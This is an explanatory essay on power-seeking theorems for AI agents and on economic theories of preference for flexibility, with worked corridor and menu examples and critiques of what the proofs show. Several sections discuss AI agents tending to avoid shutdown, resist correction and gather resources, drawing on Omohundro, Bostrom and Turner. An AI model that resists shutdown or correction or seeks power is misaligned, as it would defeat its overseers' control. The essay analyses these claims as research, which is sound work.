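# Power-seeking theorems and the economics of keeping options open

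## What is being compared, and why might the two be the same idea?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, for most goals an artificial agent might have, the best course of action keeps more options open. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have been proving them since about 2016, chiefly to find out whether capable machines with harmless-looking goals would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. Since the 1960s, economists have studied the related idea that a person who does not yet know what she will want has a reason to prefer having more to choose from later.

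A small example illustrates both ideas. An agent stands in a hall with two corridors. The left corridor ends in room A, which has no way out. The right corridor ends at three doors, which lead to rooms B, C and D. The agent can choose any one of these rooms and stay there permanently.

Which corridor is better depends on what the agent wants, and an agent that wants room A should go left. But the simplest goals are to want only one room, and three of those four goals favour the right corridor. The proportion is the same for richer goals that give each room a different value. Any four different values can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to B, C or D. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove much more general statements of this sort in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

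Now suppose a person in the hall must pick a corridor today and will find out what she likes only when she gets to the end of it. If each room is equally likely to be her favourite, she goes right, because that gives her a three in four chance of having it, compared with one in four if she goes left.

Both arguments use the same fraction, which is why they might be the same idea, but it measures different things in each. In the theorems it is a share of goals, and agents with the remaining quarter of the goals go into room A and do very well there. In the economic story it is a probability that one person assigns, and she never goes left.

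### Goals, policies and menus

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In the example, the hall, the two corridors and the four rooms are the seven states, and each action leads to one next state with probability 1. The four rooms are terminal states, meaning that every action taken in a room leaves the agent there. Turner and colleagues point out that designers often represent the shutdown of a machine by a terminal state. The example is therefore relevant to AI safety if room A stands for "switched off" and the other rooms for three ways of continuing to operate.

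A reward function specifies what the agent wants by giving every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Suppose that room A has a reward of 0.8, room B 1, room C 0.5, and every other state 0. Because the reward function is separate from the building, we can keep the building fixed and ask how many of all the possible reward functions favour each action, which is how the phrase "most goals" is defined.

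A policy is a rule that picks one action for each state, for instance "go right in the hall, then take the door to C". An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, under the given reward function. In these models, every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and it has several when policies tie for best.

How much a policy collects also depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where R is the reward function. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent spends step 0 in the hall and step 1 in a corridor, and it reaches a room at step 2, so a room with reward r is worth 0.9² × 10 × r = 8.1r. Room A is worth 6.48 and room B is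 worth 8.1, so the optimal policy goes right and takes B.

If the right corridor is three steps longer, room B is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, about 5.9, and the same agent goes left. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, still goes right, because going right is worth about 95 and going left about 78. As γ approaches 1, the agent comes to care only about its average reward per step in the long run, so the length of the corridor no longer matters.

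Economists and decision theorists call a probability distribution over final outcomes a lottery. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. If a porter at the end of the right corridor assigns rooms by drawing lots, the corridor is a lottery that gives B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each. With the numbers above, its expected utility is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5, so room A, at 0.8, is better. Without the porter, the right corridor is worth 1, because the agent can choose B. The corridor is worth more than the average of its rooms only if the agent can choose among them and knows what she wants by the time she chooses.

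A menu is a set of options from which someone will choose later. The left corridor offers the menu {A} and the right corridor the menu {B, C, D}. Ahn and Sarver (2021) describe a diner who may prefer to keep both salad and steak available because she is unsure which she will want. Something can happen between choosing a menu and choosing from it. In economics, the person usually learns her own taste in that time.

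### Instrumental convergence

The theorems grew out of an informal argument that AIs with very different final goals would have much the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early and influential version of the argument. He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the same argument, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they help with nearly any goal. Omohundro also argued that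 systems able to improve themselves would become maximizers of expected utility, because any other kind of agent is open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, wasting its fuel.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it raises an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. He discussed five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people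 in modern societies even though they have no drive to do it.

Neither author made much use of the concept of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that later writers used it to group aims such as staying alive, holding resources and keeping one's options open, which all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals.

People wanted theorems mostly because the informal argument had persuaded some readers but not others. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) called the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and reported reactions at both extremes. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers. Mark Waser had argued instead that intelligent systems would be driven towards ethical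 behaviour, because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. A model in which an agent may trade, seize resources or leave a region alone at least shows which assumptions lead to each outcome. Turner and colleagues were also responding to some critics who thought that talk of power-hungry machines merely projected human instincts onto them. A proof that uses only the structure of the environment avoids this objection because it makes no assumptions about human instincts.

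A proof also needs definite assumptions, which limit what it can support. Tarsney objects that the power-seeking theorems in the machine-learning literature assume agents who maximize a discounted sum of rewards over time, and a good deal about the decisions those agents face. Bostrom's thesis, by contrast, covers a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney's own model uses decision trees and allows any ranking of final outcomes. He too assumes that agents maximize expected utility, though he doubts the argument from exploitation that Omohundro gave for this assumption.

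The economic work is older. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, published in 1964, tried to formalize a present preference for keeping one's future preferences flexible. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who rank every menu at least as high as any smaller menu it contains, and showed when they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. A separate branch studies precautionary saving, the extra saving caused by risk about the future, where savings are what keep options open. Turner and colleagues cite none of this in their survey of related work. The only economic precedent they mention is turnpike theory, which concerns the best paths for accumulating capital.

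### Where the likeness could fail

The shared arithmetic in the corridors example could be a coincidence. Whether the similarity extends beyond that example depends on three questions, including whose uncertainty is meant.

In the theorems, the agent has no uncertainty about its goal. Turner and colleagues write that "we may be unsure" which reward function an agent will optimize, but "we" refers to the people trying to predict the agent. They add that their results also hold when the reward function is known. An agent that knows its goal when it chooses between menus can be called a known-goal agent. The diner with the salad and the steak is an unsettled-goal agent, because she must choose a menu before she learns what she will want. If most goals favour the right corridor, an observer who knows nothing else about a known-goal agent should expect it to go right. But this gives the agent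 itself no reason to go right. If its goal is room A, the other goals it might have had don't matter to its choice.

Turner and colleagues compare a reward function with its relabellings, the functions that result from swapping which states get which rewards. They weight these equally, so a goal that favours room A counts as much as one that favours room B. They concede in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely in practice than others, and later that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If the designers want their robot at a charging point, and the charging point is in room A, most of the goals they are likely to write down favour the left corridor. Tarsney defends equal treatment as a way of representing ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no grounds for favouring one outcome over another.

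Economists can often do without such a count. The menu {B, C, D} contains the menu {B}, so a person who can choose freely loses nothing by having the larger one, whatever she turns out to like and however likely each taste is. Kreps's flexibility concerns comparisons like this. But the menus in the two corridors have no room in common, so to rank {B, C, D} above {A}, an economist needs a weighting of how likely the tastes are, just as Turner and colleagues need a weighting of goals.

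The result also depends on how long it takes to reach the options. When the corridors are equally long, one of Turner and colleagues' propositions shows that going right is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. When the right corridor is longer, that proposition no longer applies, and their results about where agents end up cover only the limiting case in which the agent cares about long-run average reward. The agent that turned left above had its favourite room on the right, but that room was too far away.

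Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that extra resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and so never do harm. Their theorems concern "cheap lunches", ways of getting resources that may require an initial outlay but cause no permanent loss, such as solar panels that repay the energy used to make them. Bostrom was more cautious, writing that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources may find them not worth the effort, and that rivals of similar strength complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. Even intelligence takes resources to maintain, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock for life.

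Economists have written a good deal about such holding costs, meaning what an agent gives up to keep an option available, whether or not it ever uses the option. A person who saves for a bad year gives up some spending this year, even if the bad year never comes. For the agent in the hall, we would need to know what it gives up by turning right, and for how many goals that would be too much.

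## What exactly do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later power-seeking theorems build on the model that Turner and colleagues introduced. Turner and colleagues published the final form of their theorems in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Some of these theorems hold at every discount factor but require a close match between the agent's options. Others require only a loose match but apply only to agents that care about long-run average reward.

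### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe each of the agent's options by how often it puts the agent in each state. A visit distribution lists these frequencies for one policy and one starting state, and it counts a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. In the hall, with γ = 0.9, the policy that goes right and takes room B makes 1 visit to the hall, 0.9 of a visit to the right corridor, and 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1 visits to room B. These add up to 10. The total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, because the agent is always somewhere. In symbols, the visit distribution of a policy is

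f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, and e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. If the environment involves chance, the entries are expected numbers of visits.

We calculate what an option is worth under a goal by multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding the results. Room B has a reward of 1 and the hall and corridor have 0, so the option is worth 8.1, as before.

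F(s) is the set of all visit distributions the agent can produce from state s. It has one member for room A, because the agent can only stay there. It has three for the right corridor and four for the hall. The optimal value V*(s, γ) of a state is the highest worth of any member of F(s) under the given goal.

Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no reward function and discount factor make it strictly better than all the others. Their main example, which has eight states, contains one. From the start, the agent can step into a terminal state, a left-hand area or a right-hand area, and it can't come back from any of them. From each area's entrance, the agent goes on to either of two further states. On the right, these are R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either one or step between them. On the left, they are L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 or step to L2, but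 from L2 it must go straight back to L1.

Alternating between R1 and R2 forever is dominated, because an agent that prefers one of them should stay there, and an agent that likes both equally gains nothing by moving. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because an agent that wants only L2 has no better option.

### POWER

One common view in philosophy is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by averaging. The optimal value V*(s, γ) measures how well an agent in state s could do at one goal, so its average over a probability distribution of goals measures how well the agent could do at goals in general. After two corrections, this average becomes

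POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The first correction subtracts R(s), the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The remaining discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so the total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The second correction multiplies this total by (1 − γ)/γ, which converts it into an average reward per visit from the next step on. This average stays finite and lets us compare patient agents with impatient ones.

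Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states in their example, assuming each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

In the terminal state, the agent receives the same reward forever, and that reward is a single draw that averages 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is therefore 5. Subtracting the 1/2 for the present step leaves 4.5, and dividing by 9 gives a POWER of 1/2.

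From the next step on, an agent at R1 can always be in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor.

L1 takes a little more work. Write x for the reward at L1 and y for the reward at L2. If x is higher, the agent stays and receives x at every step. If y is higher, it goes to L2 at the next step and then alternates. Each visit to L1 then comes one step after a visit to L2 and counts γ times as much, so the average reward per visit is (y + γx)/(1 + γ). We can write both cases as

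(the higher of x and y + γx)/(1 + γ).

Averaging over the draws gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 0, POWER rises to 2/3, the same as at R1, because then only the next step counts and both states offer a choice of two next steps. L1's disadvantage, that the agent can't stay in L2, matters only when later steps count.

A state's POWER can't exceed the average value of the highest reward in the environment. A state reaches that limit if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and stay there. If the rewards of n states are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit is n/(n + 1). For a state that reaches the limit, a third option raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, while a tenth raises it only from 0.9 to about 0.91.

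Turner and colleagues also prove that if the agent can go from one state to another in one step, and back again in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A very patient agent therefore gains or loses much POWER only through moves that it cannot quickly undo.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses POWER instead of an older measure called empowerment, partly because empowerment can give misleading results. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps, and it can change depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Empowerment can also be equal in two environments when only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a final state independently,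 which gives it more control.

An action seeks at least as much POWER as another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. The comparison depends on the distribution of goals. For example, if we are certain that the agent only wants to be in the terminal state, that state has the most POWER.

### A vote among relabelled goals

The optimality probability of an action is the probability, under a given distribution of reward functions, that at least one optimal policy takes it. In the hall, if the corridors carry no reward and the four rooms' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, going right has an optimality probability of 3/4. Optimality probability depends on the distribution, just as POWER does. Someone who is sure that the agent wants room A should assign going left an optimality probability of 1.

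To make a claim that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with all its relabellings, which together make up its orbit. Any state can carry reward, including the hall and the corridors, so the goal of wanting only one state has an orbit of seven members, one for each state. Four of them favour going right (the right corridor, B, C and D), two favour going left (the left corridor and A), and wanting only the hall favours neither. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote, which going right wins 4 to 2 with one abstention.

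Distributions have orbits too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent wants only room A and a 10 per cent chance that it wants only room B. Relabelling can replace A with any of the seven states and B with any of the other six, so this distribution has 42 relabellings. Going right has the higher optimality probability in 28 of them, and going left does in the other 14.

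One quantity is at least as great as another "for most" distributions if it wins or ties this vote in the orbit of every distribution in the class. Distributions for which the two quantities are equal count for neither side. So "most" guarantees only that the first quantity is at least as great as the second for at least half of each orbit. Thorstad restates the definition with a strict majority, but then the theorems would be false. A reward function that gives every state the same number has only itself in its orbit and counts for neither side, so neither side has a majority.

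If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, relabelling the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. "For most" then becomes an ordinary inequality, which is why the POWER values for L1 and R1 above can be compared directly.

### What holds at every discount factor

Turner and colleagues compare two sets of options by looking for a copy of one inside the other. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if some exchange of state labels turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). The exchange may only swap states in pairs or leave them alone. After the exchange, the visits must also match at every discount factor, which in practice means they come at the same times. In the hall, swapping the left corridor with the right one and room A with room B turns the option "left, then A" into "right, then B".

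Their Proposition 6.6 compares two states. If F(s) contains a copy of the undominated members of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. If s also has an undominated option with no counterpart among those of s′, the reverse statement is false at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. R1 meets both conditions relative to L1, because the agent can do at R1 whatever it can do at L1, and can also move to R2 and stay there.

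The proof matches each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger. Suppose that under some goal the best option from s′ is worth 10 and the best from s is worth 6. Each option from s′ has a copy among the options from s. Swapping the rewards in the same way as the labels gives each copy what its original earned before, so s is now worth at least 10. Each option from s′ now earns what its copy earned before, so s′ is worth at most 6 and the new goal favours s.

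Repeating the swap recovers the original goal, so two different goals never have the same partner. The goals that favour s′ therefore can't outnumber those that favour s. The same argument works if we average over a distribution of goals instead of taking a single goal.

The same argument applies to the 24 ways of assigning four different values to the rooms. Swapping the values of A and B pairs each assignment with another. The 6 assignments with the highest value in A pair with the 6 that have the highest value in B. The other 12, with the highest value in C or D, pair among themselves, and all of them favour going right. So at least one assignment in every pair favours the right corridor.

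The proof alone guarantees only that going right is best for at least half of the assignments. To get to three quarters, we also have to swap A with C and with D. If the right corridor led to 999 rooms, a single swap would still guarantee only at least half, although going right would be best for 99.9 per cent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues think that more complex environments probably give stronger incentives, but they leave open whether having a million such swaps instead of one guarantees this.

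Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to actions. Suppose the options that follow action a contain a copy of those that follow action a′. Then two conclusions hold at every discount factor, each with its own condition:

- Action a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions, provided that the agent can't return to the present state after taking a′. If it could return, it would get back everything the present state offers.
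- Action a has at least as high an optimality probability as a′ for most distributions, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking a, a′ or an action with the same effect as one of them.

Each conclusion needs its own proof because an action that leads to more POWER need not be optimal for more goals.

A small change to the hall shows why the condition on optimality matters. Suppose the hall also has doors that lead straight into B, C and D. An agent that wants one of these rooms now uses its door, which gets it there a step sooner. Of the seven goals of wanting a single state, the left corridor is the best choice for two and the right corridor for only one, wanting to be in the right corridor itself. The right corridor still leads to three rooms and the left to one, but the agent now has a faster way to reach the three.

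Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition would also apply to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces the robot's options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. They admit, though, that such close symmetries are hard to find, and lengthening the right corridor by one step would destroy the copy.

### What holds only for average reward

The looser results ignore how long the agent takes to arrive. They use recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Starting from the hall, the agent has four possible distributions, each with all its time in one room. The eight-state example has six. In four of them the agent stays in a single state (the terminal state, L1, R1 or R2), and in the other two it divides its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2.

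An average-optimal policy maximizes long-run average reward per step. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could settle into, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. It also requires all other undominated patterns to avoid the states that occur in these two sets, so that swapping labels between the sets doesn't change what the alternatives are worth. Under these conditions, for most distributions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to settle into the larger set as the smaller. If the larger set has an undominated pattern outside the copy, the reverse statement fails.

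Lengthening the right corridor does not affect this theorem. Turner and colleagues expect it to apply to many environments with regular layouts. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns fall into three similar groups. For most goals, settling in one of two given rooms is then at least as likely to be optimal as settling in the third.

The theorem concerns where the agent ends up, and in general it doesn't determine what the agent does on the way. But at a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with the larger set tends to be average-optimal. Proposition 6.12, a parallel result about states, shows that this action also tends to seek more POWER when γ = 1.

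POWER is continuous in the discount factor, so if an action strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work.

### Avoiding shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies when an agent can reach at least two states in which it can stay forever. For most distributions, ending up somewhere other than a given one of these states is at least as likely to be average-optimal as staying in it. If the agent can reach at least three such states, the reverse statement fails.

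The corollary applies as much to a robot idling in the middle of a room as to shutdown. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay at that spot, but they may pass through it or pause there. Shutdown, however, is a terminal state in the model, so a robot that enters it can't leave. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration, keeping its rules but letting the reward function vary instead of using the usual score. At one point the player dies by going left, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. Staying alive tends to be average-optimal, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the score.

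The strength of this tendency depends on the environment. In the eight-state example with independent uniform rewards, the terminal state is the best place to end up for about 24 per cent of reward functions. The corollary alone guarantees only that this share is at most half. In his doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) draws the stronger conclusion that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. That conclusion requires the further assumption that the agent's goal is something like a random pick from an orbit, not one that its designers carefully specified.

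Thorstad, a critic of these arguments, also overstates what the theorems prove on one point. He applies the result about keeping options open to the eight-state example and concludes that going left beats shutdown at every discount factor. The result doesn't apply there, because no option on the left is a copy of shutting down. An agent that shuts down enters the terminal state at the first step and stays there, whereas an agent that goes left has to pass through an entrance state first.

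The conclusion is also false. Take the goals that give a reward of 0 to one state and 1 to all the others. If the 0 is in the terminal state, going left is optimal and shutting down is not. If it is in the left entrance or L1, both of which an agent that goes left must pass through, shutting down is optimal and going left is not. In the other five cases both are optimal. So at every discount factor between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal for seven of these goals and going left for six. In the two cases where going left is not optimal, the agent can still avoid shutdown without losing reward by going right. But Turner and colleagues claim the general tendency to avoid shutdown only for average reward.

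### What the authors do not claim

Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. The theorems concern optimal policies, and the policies that machines learn in complicated environments are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the work to agents that don't choose optimally in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in, while in most real tasks an agent sees only part of its situation. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over but don't prove it. They add that irregular randomness in an environment can prevent one set of long-run patterns from being an exact copy of another, and that a theory of "almost similar" sets has yet to be developed.

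Extrapolating from its results, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" only conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. None of the theorems mentions resources or other agents, and the paper says there is not yet a formal understanding of if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

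Thorstad argues that an agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whether it wants to save the whales or to rule. Showing that an agent would resist being switched off does not by itself show that it would take control from people. He also argues that an agent that likes to keep its options open need not want to disempower humanity, because doing so might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

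Turner and colleagues also assume that a reward function reasonably describes a trained agent's goals. In a footnote to a later version of the paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, they write that this is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, and that sometimes it isn't true at all.

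## What does economics mean by a preference for flexibility?

Economists who study flexibility start from a person's choices between menus and infer what she expects to want, whereas the power-seeking theorems start from a goal and show which choices serve it best.

In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans explained that his 1962 paper was an attempt to get round difficulties he had met in a study of economic growth. He thought a present preference for flexibility might offer a way to do so. The flexibility could be between different goods at the same date, between different ways of spreading the same goods over time, or both. For example, a factory that can make either tractors or bicycles keeps open the choice between goods, and storing grain keeps open the choice of when to eat it. Koopmans left it to further analysis to show whether the idea was workable.

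Kreps made the idea workable by modelling only the choice of a menu now. The later choice of an item from that menu comes in only when we interpret the results. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) illustrates this with someone who decides today which menu she will face at a dinner several months away.

### Two conditions on choices between menus

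Suppose the possible dishes are steak and chicken, and a diner is certain that she will want steak. The menus {steak} and {steak, chicken} are equally good for her, because she will order steak from either, and both are better than {chicken}. Anyone who is certain of her tastes values a menu only by its best item, so merging two menus gives her one that is exactly as good as the better of the two.

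A diner who ranks the menu {steak, chicken} above both {steak} and {chicken} can't be certain of her tastes. Adding a dish to the menu helps only if she might turn out to prefer it to the other, so no single ranking of the two dishes explains both menu rankings.

Kreps considered a finite list of options and a person who can rank all the menus made up of them. Let A, B and C now stand for any menus, not for rooms. He imposed two conditions on the ranking:

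- A menu is at least as good as any menu inside it. In symbols, if B ⊆ A, then A ≿ B, where ⊆ means "lies inside" and ≿ means "is at least as good as".
- If adding B to A brings no gain, then adding B to A together with C brings none either. In symbols, if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C, where ∪ merges menus and ∼ means "is as good as".

The first condition is the preference for flexibility itself. It allows ties, so the diner who is certain of wanting steak satisfies it too. Someone who would pay to keep cake off the menu violates it.

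The second condition holds for any diner who cares only about the dish she ends up with. Suppose she gains nothing when a restaurant that serves only steak adds fish. Then she never prefers fish to steak, whatever her mood, so she should also gain nothing when a restaurant that serves steak and chicken adds fish. A diner might break the condition if, for example, she thinks a restaurant with three dishes looks respectable and one with fewer does not.

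### From choices to taste states

Kreps proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions chooses as if she had a list of taste states, meaning possible future preferences, and expected to learn which one was hers before ordering. The value of a menu is

V(A) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over the options b in A.

Here U(b, s) is the utility of option b in taste state s. The formula takes the best utility the menu offers in each state and adds these up over all states. POWER similarly averages the best attainable reward over many goals.

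Suppose the diner has two taste states. In one, steak is worth 3 and chicken 1, and in the other, steak is worth 1 and chicken 2. Then {steak} is worth 3 + 1 = 4, {chicken} is worth 1 + 2 = 3, and {steak, chicken} is worth 3 + 2 = 5. So she prefers the menu with both dishes to either single-dish menu, as in the example above.

We can build the taste states from the ranking, so we don't have to assume them in advance. For any menu A, let A⁺ be A plus every option that wouldn't improve A if we added it. Then define a taste state in which everything in A⁺ is worth 0 and everything else is worth 1, so that a person in this state wants exactly the options that would improve A.

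For the diner who is certain of wanting steak, {chicken}⁺ is {chicken}, which gives a taste state that favours steak. Her {steak}⁺ is {steak, chicken}, because adding chicken to a steak-only menu doesn't improve it for her. Both dishes are worth 0 in the resulting state, so we can drop it, which leaves her with one taste state. For the diner who ranks the two-dish menu above both one-dish menus, {chicken}⁺ is also {chicken}, but {steak}⁺ is {steak}. She therefore has two taste states, one favouring steak and one favouring chicken.

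This procedure works for every ranking that satisfies the two conditions. Under the second condition, options that bring no gain when added one at a time also bring none when added together, so A⁺ is exactly as good as A. One menu ranks above another whenever it does better in some taste state and worse in none. Kreps also showed that we can always choose the utilities so that adding them across taste states reproduces the whole ranking.

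The result does not show that the diner has a list of moods in mind. Dekel and colleagues compare it with the statistician Leonard Savage's treatment of probability, in which a person bets as if she had assigned probabilities to events, whether or not she has ever thought about them. They were mainly interested in people who know that they can't foresee everything. A diner may have no idea what could put her off steak before the dinner, and still want chicken on the menu in case something does. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether such a person really foresees her possible tastes or only behaves as if she did.

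### Menus of lotteries

The weakness of Kreps's result is that many lists of taste states can fit the same ranking of menus. Dekel and colleagues show this with someone who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and is indifferent between menus of equal length. Suppose the options are steak, chicken and fish. Each list below has three taste states, and the numbers are each dish's utilities in states 1, 2 and 3.

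| Dish | One-favourite tastes | Strict tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Fish | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With the one-favourite tastes, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With the strict tastes, they are worth 3, 5 and 6, so both lists reproduce the ranking. The lists have no taste in common, because every taste in the first has a tie between two dishes and no taste in the second does. Combining them gives a list of six tastes that also fits. So we can't tell from the ranking which tastes the diner thinks she might have, or even how many.

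The solution is to let menus contain lotteries. Suppose the kitchen also offers two dishes that are decided by a coin toss. One is chicken or fish, and the other is steak or chicken. Suppose too that the diner ranks lotteries by expected utility in each taste state. She can have a menu of steak and the chicken-or-fish dish, or the same menu with the steak-or-chicken dish added.

With the one-favourite tastes, she gains nothing from adding the steak-or-chicken dish. She orders steak in state 1, and in states 2 and 3 the chicken-or-fish dish is worth 1.5 to her, at least as much as the steak-or-chicken dish. Both menus are therefore worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5. With the strict tastes, steak and the chicken-or-fish dish are each worth only 1 in state 2, while the steak-or-chicken dish is worth 1.5, so adding it raises the value of the menu from 4.5 to 5. If she prefers the larger menu, the one-favourite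 list is wrong, and if she is indifferent between the menus, the strict list is wrong.

Dekel and colleagues prove that only one list of tastes can fit a given ranking of menus, provided that every taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose instead that two lists fit the same ranking and only one of them includes a certain taste. If we draw lotteries as points in a diagram, an expected-utility taste has straight indifference curves. We can then construct a menu with a straight edge for each taste on either list, so that each taste would be better off only with a lottery beyond its edge.

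Removing the edge for the disputed taste expands the menu on that side. The new lotteries improve the best available option for that taste only. The larger menu is therefore better under the list that includes the taste, while the two menus are equally good under the other, so the lists can't both fit the same ranking. This proof covers finite lists. A similar result holds for infinite lists, apart from some limiting tastes that don't affect any choice.

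Because the list is now unique, we can compare people. If one diner values every addition to a menu that another diner values, the first diner's list contains every taste that makes the second want flexibility.

This uniqueness holds if the person neither gains nor loses from being allowed to randomize among the items on her menu. Adding up the taste states is justified only under a stronger condition, independence. For a probability λ, the mixture λA + (1 − λ)C consists of all the lotteries that give an item from A with probability λ and an item from C otherwise. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then λA + (1 − λ)C is better than λB + (1 − λ)C, for every λ greater than 0 and every menu C. The argument for independence is that the two mixtures differ only when the person gets an item from A or B, so her preference between A and B should determine which mixture she prefers.

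The original theorem about addition contained an error in its continuity conditions, which rule out sudden jumps in the ranking. *Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) gives a corrected version with a full proof. For someone who never ranks a larger menu below a smaller one inside it, the corrected version has three conditions. She ranks all menus consistently, her ranking satisfies independence, and if she ranks A above B and B above C, then she ranks some mixture of A and C above B and some other mixture below it. These conditions hold exactly when the value of a menu is a sum over expected-utility taste states with positive weights.

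Klaus Nehring (1999) obtained a unique list in another way, as Dekel and colleagues describe. He studied choices in which the menu a person gets depends on an uncertain event, and he allowed only tastes with two levels of utility, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The value of a menu is then the total weight of the tastes it can satisfy. This usually requires more taste states. For example, a taste that gives steak a utility of 2, chicken 1 and fish 0 splits into one for which only steak is satisfactory and one for which both steak and chicken are.

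### When a smaller menu is better

Uniqueness also allowed Dekel and colleagues to drop the condition that a larger menu is never worse. People sometimes prefer a smaller menu, for reasons such as strategy, avoiding temptation, or the effort of analysing a long one. Without the condition, taste states in the model can have negative weights, so the best utility a menu offers in such a state counts against it.

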